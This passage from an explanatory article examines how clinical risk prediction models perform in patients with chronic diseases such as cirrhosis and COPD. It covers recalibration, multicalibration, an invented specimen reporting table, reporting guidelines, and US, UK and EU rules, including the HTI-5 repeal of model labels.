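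The largest gains in net benefit were 0.0027 in kidney disease and 0.0039 in arthritis. Per 1,000 patients, that is 2.7 and 3.9 more correct treatments with the same number of needless ones, or about 24 and 35 fewer needless treatments with the same number of correct ones. (The paper's text gives figures ten times as high, which don't follow from its formula.) At a threshold of 2.5% there was almost no gain, probably because nearly all these patients were already above it.

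Correcting a 29% error in the total number of events therefore improved few treatment decisions. The paper gives no confidence intervals for net benefit, so chance could explain some of the gain. It also added location and disease at the same time, so some of the improvement may not be due to the diseases.

Some newer equations take more account of kidney disease. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* explains that PREVENT has optional inputs for albumin in the urine, a sign of kidney damage, and for neighborhood deprivation. Someone has to measure and record these inputs, and the equations need separate versions for patients with missing values. More inputs also don't always improve predictions. In Swedish data, *Integrating social and cardiometabolic risk factors in predicting cardiometabolic multimorbidity* found that social and geographic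 factors slightly improved predictions of any cardiometabolic disease but not of having several.

Leaving a relevant characteristic out of a model can also harm patients. *Designing equitable algorithms* estimates that a diabetes model without race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. It would also screen about 9% of white patients who could expect the drawbacks of screening to outweigh its benefits. Using race as an input is controversial, but few people object to using a diagnosis. The main danger with a diagnosis is that the model may learn the effect of past treatment. An expert then has to edit the model's term for that diagnosis, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.

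### Recalibrating within a group

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its output. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Changing a raises or lowers every risk, and changing b spreads the risks out or moves them closer together. If a model predicts half the true odds for everyone with cirrhosis, the correction doubles the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes 18%.

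*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) tested this method on three cancer survival models' own predictions, and calibration improved in all three. The models had ranked patients well but given them the wrong probabilities. The correction applied to one point in time, so a hospital that also uses predictions for other periods would need to check those separately.

Recalibration takes little work, but it needs enough events in the group. With 22 deaths among 100 patients with cirrhosis and 11 predicted, the 95% confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.9, so the correction could be badly wrong. Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of patients within the group as long as b is positive, but it can move the whole group up or down a hospital's list, which may be what a care program needs.

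### Calibrating many overlapping groups

A patient with COPD, heart failure and kidney disease belongs to three groups, and separate corrections for each may conflict. Multicalibration aims to make predictions right in many overlapping groups at once. The original method works roughly like this:

1. Sort the predictions into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. In each group and range, compare the average prediction with the actual event rate.
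3. Where they differ by more than a set tolerance, shift those patients' predictions toward the actual rate.
4. Repeat until no group and range exceeds the tolerance.

Ten diseases and ten ranges of predicted risk make 100 combinations, many with few patients. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies the division into ranges as an obstacle to a useful method. It also cites an earlier finding that, on some benchmark tasks, models with ordinary calibration were better calibrated across groups than models whose developers had held back training data for a separate multicalibration step. A hospital should therefore try ordinary calibration first, especially if it has little data.

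Another approach is to require calibration during training. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) tested GRADUATE, a method that does this for models of survival time. GRADUATE had the best calibration in the whole population, but in subgroups it often had a lower concordance index than the other methods. That trade-off would be good for a statin decision, which depends on the level of risk, but might be bad for a program that selects the patients with the highest predicted risk.

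### Separate thresholds and separate models

If a model is calibrated in every group and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, one threshold is best for all of them. A different threshold makes sense when either condition fails. The best threshold is

t = H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of treating someone who wouldn't have had the event and B is the benefit of treating someone who would. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%. If a disease doubles the harm, for instance because a blood thinner causes more bleeding in people with cirrhosis, the threshold for those patients rises to 18%.

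When a model is miscalibrated for some patients, doctors can compensate by changing the treatment threshold for them. If patients with a predicted risk of 6% have an actual risk of 10%, a doctor who wants to treat at an actual risk of 10% should act at a predicted risk of 6%. Staff then have to know which patients the special rule covers, and NEWS2's second oxygen scale shows how easily they can apply such a rule to the wrong patients.

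Using a separate model for each disease lets every input have a different effect in each one, but each model is trained on fewer patients. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues compared this approach with a single model for everyone, using records from 5.8 million people. They also tried penalizing differences in performance between groups, and training models to improve performance in the group where it was worst. Their groups included people with diabetes, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis, as well as groups by race, ethnicity and sex.

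The single model usually had the highest AUROC in each group. Some alternatives were better calibrated and gave slightly more net benefit at the standard thresholds. But once the team adjusted each model's thresholds for its calibration errors, no alternative beat the single model in any group. The single model's inputs included diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that a model without them would do as well. Only about a fifth of patients had records covering the full ten years, so the team estimated the results by giving those patients extra weight.

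Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues likewise found that separate diabetes models for each ethnic group did about as well as one model with ethnicity as an input. To reduce the shortage of data, they had also trained each separate model on data from similar people in other groups.

### More data, or no model

Data from more patients help when a model has had too few to learn from, but not when the outcome is badly recorded or nothing in the records predicts the emergency. Collecting the data can take years for a rare disease, and patients from other hospitals may differ in their treatment as well as their illness. Before paying for more data, a developer can train the model on a quarter, then half, then all of the group's existing patients, and compare its performance in the group each time. If performance has stopped improving, more of the same data probably won't help much.

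A hospital can also stop using a model in the group where it fails. Net benefit can inform this decision because it compares using the model with treating everyone or no one in that group. In the invented example, doctors should ignore the score and treat all the patients with the disease. That may be practical for a cheap drug, but a hospital can't send an emergency team to every patient with cirrhosis. If it switches off an alert for these patients, it has to rely on clinicians' judgment, so it should first measure how many emergencies clinicians catch in this group without the alert.

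## Reporting the results: tables, guidelines and legal duties

A hospital that wants to know whether a model works in patients with cirrhosis needs the size of that group, the number of events, the errors at the threshold its staff will use, and what the developer did about any gap. A statement that the model performed well across subgroups is not enough. Few published studies give these figures for chronic diseases, and the main US and European rules on medical AI don't specifically require them.

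### A specimen table

The table below uses invented numbers. The model estimates the risk of dying within 30 days of admission and triggers an alert at 10%. The hospital tested it on 20,000 patients, using each patient's first admission in 2025 and only diagnoses recorded before that admission. It had no earlier records for 2,000 of them and reports those patients separately, so the table covers the other 18,000. Brackets after a performance measure give 95% confidence intervals.

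| | COPD | No COPD | Cirrhosis | No cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Code J43 or J44 before admission | Neither code | Code K70.3 or K74.3–K74.6 before admission | None of these codes |
| Label correct on chart review | 88 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Group chosen in advance | Yes | Comparison | Yes | Comparison |
| Patients | 1,800 | 16,200 | 400 | 17,600 |
| Deaths (rate) | 144 (8.0%) | 486 (3.0%) | 48 (12.0%) | 582 (3.3%) |
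| Deaths predicted | 150 | 490 | 30 | 610 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.96 (0.82–1.12) | 0.99 (0.91–1.08) | 1.60 (1.23–2.09) | 0.95 (0.88–1.03) |
| AUROC | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.77 (0.69–0.85) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) |
| AUROC expected from the predicted risks | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 65% (57–73) | 47% (43–52) | 58% (44–71) | 51% (47–55) |
| False alerts per 100 survivors | 21 (19–23) | 5 (5–6) | 20 (16–24) | 7 (6–7) |
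| Positive predictive value | 21% (18–25) | 21% (19–24) | 29% (21–39) | 21% (19–23) |
| Deaths without an alert (predicted) | 50 (52) | 257 (259) | 20 (12) | 287 (299) |
| Action | Wards told to expect more false alerts | None | Warning beside the score; correction awaiting a test on 2026 patients | None |

In patients with COPD, the AUROC is 0.06 lower than in other patients (interval for the difference 0.01 to 0.11). Case mix explains most of this difference, because the expected AUROC is also lower. The predicted number of deaths is about right, and an alert is as likely to be correct as in other patients. But survivors with COPD set off four times as many false alerts, so a ward with many such patients needs enough staff to answer the alerts.

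The most serious problem is in patients with cirrhosis, for whom the model predicted 30 deaths and 48 occurred. Judged by sensitivity alone, the model would seem to work better in these patients than in those without cirrhosis (58% compared with 51%). The danger is clearest among patients who set off no alert, where 20 of the 303 with cirrhosis died (6.6%), compared with 287 of the 16,164 without it (1.8%).

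Readers can use the chart review to adjust for wrong labels. The model underestimated risk by 4.5 percentage points in patients labeled with cirrhosis and overestimated it by 0.2 points in the others, a gap of 4.7 points. If the coding errors are unrelated to the model's errors, dividing by 0.91 (0.92 + 0.99 − 1) gives a true gap of about 5.2 points.

A doctor on a night shift won't read this table. When a patient has cirrhosis on record, the screen should show two sentences beside the score:

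> This score underestimates the risk of death in patients with cirrhosis. In 2025, it predicted 30 deaths among 400 of these patients, but 48 died. A score below 10% is not a reason to reduce monitoring in these patients.

The first sentence gives the direction and size of the error in numbers of patients, which are easier to grasp than a ratio of 1.60. The second describes what the doctor should do differently. Doctors don't need a similar warning for patients with COPD, because those patients' predicted risks are about right and an extra message would only distract. The warning can't help patients whose cirrhosis nobody has recorded.

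There is a little evidence that clinicians want this information. Lu, Sattler and colleagues audited two models at Stanford that predict death within a year, then presented the results to 10 clinicians (*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, 2022). All 10 said that performance in subgroups would affect their decision to use a model, and nine said the same about calibration. These are stated intentions from a very small group, and the survey didn't test whether the results changed anyone's care.

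The audit took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. It covered sex, age, race and ethnicity but not chronic disease, although one of the models already used cancer, heart disease and lung disease as inputs. Reporting results by disease might have needed much more data. Lu and colleagues calculated that estimating the overall observed-to-expected ratio to within about a third required 176 patients in primary care, 66 in general hospital medicine and 19 in the cancer wards, where they expected 70% of patients to have the outcome. A sample of 19 is too small to show much about each comorbidity. The team asked doctors whether a patient's death would surprise them instead of waiting for deaths, which would have taken too long.

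### Groups too small to judge or to publish

Suppose the same hospital had also planned to check the model in cystic fibrosis and found 31 patients, three of whom died. If the model predicted two deaths, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 1.5, with an interval from about 0.3 to 4.4. The table should list cystic fibrosis as "too few patients to judge". Leaving it out would hide a planned comparison, and writing "no significant difference" would suggest that the model works well in these patients.

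Small numbers can also identify people. Someone who knows that a neighbor with cystic fibrosis was in the hospital could learn a lot from a table that splits three deaths by age and sex. The US Medicare agency doesn't let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 from its data, and the hospital could follow the same rule by writing "fewer than 11 deaths".

Replacing one number isn't enough if readers can work it out from the others. If the table gives 630 deaths overall and 627 in patients without cystic fibrosis, readers can subtract to find that three patients with cystic fibrosis died. They can also get that number from a death rate of 9.7% among 31 patients. So the hospital also has to leave out the rate and the comparison group's exact count. It can still give the exact figures to its own safety team, or combine data from several years or hospitals until the group is large enough to publish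 and to judge.

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend that the data behind a model include patients' relevant characteristics, but only as group totals if individual records could identify or endanger someone. For a very rare disease, even the totals may be too revealing.

### How seldom studies report subgroup results

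The most quoted count comes from *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They reviewed 45 prominent papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, meaning a measure such as equalized odds, which requires two groups to have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate.

Rountree and colleagues also found that comparing performance between groups, for example the AUROC in men and women, was "somewhat common", but the papers lacked a formal fairness metric and a discussion of what the differences meant. The disputes over equal error rates suggest that a paper can give doctors the information they need without equalized odds, provided it reports calibration and errors at the threshold for each group. Rountree and colleagues didn't count how many papers did that.

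It doesn't count reporting by comorbidity either. Some of the papers were about people who already had a chronic disease, but a model built only for such people can't show whether models work less well for them than for others. The closest figure is still from Liu and colleagues' review, where health condition ranked seventh. The studies in that review were all designed to examine fairness, so ordinary model papers probably compare patients by health condition even less often.

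The 45 papers are also a selective sample. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 Google Scholar results for each disease and kept papers from high-impact journals with many citations (more than 100 for the cardiovascular papers). Highly cited papers tend to be older, and newer work may be better. In January 2025 the researchers searched PubMed for "fairness" and "risk prediction" and found five papers outside the original sample that presented new models and made fairness metrics central to the evaluation.

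The main search dates from November 2023, five months before the current reporting guideline came out, so it can't show whether the guideline has changed reporting. A newer review, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, checked nine studies against the guideline. Only one fully reported how it had handled fairness, and six didn't mention it. These results are discouraging, but the studies tested language models that read breast cancer pathology reports, not models that predict risk. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents a standard way to score papers against the guideline, which should make counts in different fields easier to compare. Reviewers would have to add their own question about chronic disease, because the guideline doesn't mention it.

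### Three sets of recommendations

That guideline is TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 27 items, which apply equally to simple scores and machine learning. Under item 23a, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". The "eg" allows authors to include disease groups, but nothing prompts them to do so. The definition of fairness likewise lists age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status as examples.

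Several other items would help a reader interpret a gap by disease, even though none was written with that in mind:

- Item 6c covers the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them, which matters when treatment hides risk, as it probably did for pneumonia patients with asthma.
- Item 8a covers how researchers measured the outcome and whether they did so consistently across sociodemographic groups. The same question applies to heart failure that goes unrecorded in people with COPD.
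- Item 12f covers any recalibration, including for particular groups.
- Item 20b covers the number of patients and events, the amount of missing data, and differences between key demographic groups.

The separate checklist for abstracts includes overall performance but not performance in subgroups. A doctor who reads only the abstract may therefore never learn of a gap, even if the paper follows every recommendation. A paper can also follow the checklist completely and report a very poor model. Collins and colleagues describe the items as a minimum and stress that the checklist doesn't measure a study's quality.

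*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about testing it. An assessor asks, for example, whether the patients were representative, the sample was large enough, and the inputs would be available at the time of prediction. A model that relies on discharge codes to make predictions during a hospital stay would fail the last question.

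None of the 34 questions, as the paper summarizes them, is about performance in subgroups. A study could therefore be rated at low risk of bias without reporting results for any disease group. In their discussion, Moons and colleagues say that data should include people with "different health conditions or comorbidities", but researchers can include many patients with cirrhosis and still report only the average performance across all patients.

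The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues present, come closest to covering the specimen table. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, of which 18 concern how to document a dataset and 11 how to use one. Diagnoses and blood test results appear among the characteristics that can define a group. The relevant steps are:

1. Name in advance the groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm, using earlier research, clinicians' knowledge and patients' experience (2.2a).
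2. Report performance in each of these groups with a measure of uncertainty, and explain any group that the data can't cover (2.2d).
3. Look for gaps in other groups that nobody expected (2.2e).
4. Report anything done to change performance between groups, including different thresholds (2.2f).

Chronic disease fits all four steps. It is still easy to overlook, because the characteristics suggested for the third step include sex, age, caste, tribe, disability and pregnancy, but no diseases. For the second step, Alderman and colleagues want each group compared with the whole study population as well as with the other groups, but comparing a group with the whole population can exaggerate a gap in AUROC.

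All three documents are advisory, but journals, funders or regulators can make them compulsory, and a hospital can write them into a purchase contract. By 2022, Lu and colleagues had counted at least 15 guidelines for reporting models, and they noted that both published models and those in use often lacked the recommended information.

### The US label for predictive tools, and its repeal

The United States requires something like a food label for predictive models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, includes this requirement in its certification program for health records software. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to show users 31 "source attributes". These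 include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks.

The duty covered tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, according to the law firm Covington's blog post *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026). A sepsis alert sold with the records system needed a label, but a model that a hospital had built for itself generally did not. The label didn't have to include separate results for patients with chronic diseases, so a developer could comply by describing good average performance.

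ONC has now repealed the requirement through a rule known as HTI-5, finalized on October 26, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule eliminates these "model cards". The official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), was published on October 28 and takes effect on December 27, except for some sections that start on January 1, 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the change to decision support for the earlier date. In early December 2026, the old duty therefore still formally applies, but only for a few more weeks.

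The final rule keeps the repeal but drops much of the original plan. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification requirements. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the result as significantly scaled back from the proposal.

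ONC proposed the change because nobody had shown the labels to be clinically useful and because it fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*. In the final rule, ONC argues more generally that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need and make it easier for new companies to compete. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the labels cost.

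The first reason has some merit, because the Stanford survey shows only that clinicians say they want such information, not that a label improves care. But the requirement had been in effect for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to find out whether labels help. Dropping it will probably matter most to hospitals that buy their models, since they were already less likely than hospitals with their own models to check accuracy or bias.

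The repeal removes a convenient place to publish results for patients with chronic diseases, though developers never had to produce those results. Developers can still publish them, and hospitals can still refuse to buy a model without them. ONC calls the certification program voluntary, but Nonalgorithmic points out that in practice hospitals depend on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programs. Hospitals can go beyond the certification requirements in a purchase contract, which could require the specimen table for five named diseases, updated every year.

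### When a model counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some risk models as medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A points score that a doctor can add up by hand easily meets that condition, but a neural network that gives only a probability may not.

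If a model is a device, its maker is legally required to meet the FDA's requirements before selling it, unless an exemption applies. The FDA can ask for evidence about particular groups of patients during its review. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups and includes an example of a model card. FDA guidance is advice, so a company may satisfy the law in another way.

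A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has checked a score in people with heart failure. The score may not count as a medical device, and even if it does, the FDA's review may have concentrated on other groups. The hospital should ask the seller for the score's results in patients with heart failure.

### Discrimination law, and when a disease is a disability

US law protects people with disabilities, but a diagnosis is not in itself a protected characteristic. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so it includes both paper scores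 and neural networks.

As issued, the rule prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. From May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties are binding, but they don't include testing a model in every disease group or publishing the results.

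Tying the second duty to a tool's inputs leaves a gap in coverage. A model with COPD as an input may fall under the duty when the disease amounts to a disability. A model without it, such as the original NEWS, may not, although leaving out the disease can be the very reason that it works badly in these patients. The general ban still covers such a tool, but nothing in the second duty would lead a hospital to look for the problem. (Many such models do use age, which would bring them under the duty for a different reason.)

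The usual definition of a disability comes from the Americans with Disabilities Act: a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits one or more major life activities. Since amendments passed in 2008, these activities include breathing and major bodily functions, such as those of the respiratory and circulatory systems. Many people with chronic diseases qualify because a disease that comes and goes counts if it is substantially limiting when active, and because the test generally ignores the benefit of treatment. Someone with well-controlled asthma may therefore qualify if the disease would be substantially limiting without an inhaler.

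Severe COPD and symptomatic heart failure will usually meet this definition. Early cirrhosis without symptoms is less certain, and the answer depends on the person as well as the diagnosis. Hospital records don't show who is legally disabled, so auditing by diagnosis is a practical substitute, but the two groups differ. For example, an audit of everyone with a COPD code will include some people whose disease is too mild to qualify.

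A performance gap is also not necessarily illegal discrimination. The 0.06 difference in AUROC for COPD in the specimen table comes mostly from case mix and is unlikely to be illegal. A hospital would have more trouble defending itself if it knew that a score underestimated risk in people with cirrhosis and kept using low scores to deny them closer monitoring. Good records of what a hospital found and did would help show that its efforts were reasonable.

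Britain's Equality Act 2010 takes a similar approach but defines disability differently, as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on a person's ability to carry out normal daily activities. Long-term generally means at least 12 months. Cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis count as disabilities from diagnosis. Public bodies, including NHS hospitals, must also consider how their policies affect disabled people. This duty could apply to a decision to adopt an early warning score, but it doesn't prescribe any statistical test.

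### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has binding requirements that come closer to the specimen table. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that triages patients in emergency care. They also include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups on whom it is meant to be used.

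Neither article mentions chronic diseases. A model for general hospital wards is clearly meant to be used on people with COPD and heart failure, so there is a good argument that its instructions should include results for them. But a developer could disagree, because the act requires such results only "when appropriate". The act also doesn't specify which measures to report or how large a group has to be.

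Simple points charts such as NEWS probably fall outside the act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. However, the evidence that NEWS works differently in patients with a chronic disease is stronger than the same kind of evidence for most machine learning models.

The original timetable applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the act for their deadline, because many older summaries give the original dates.
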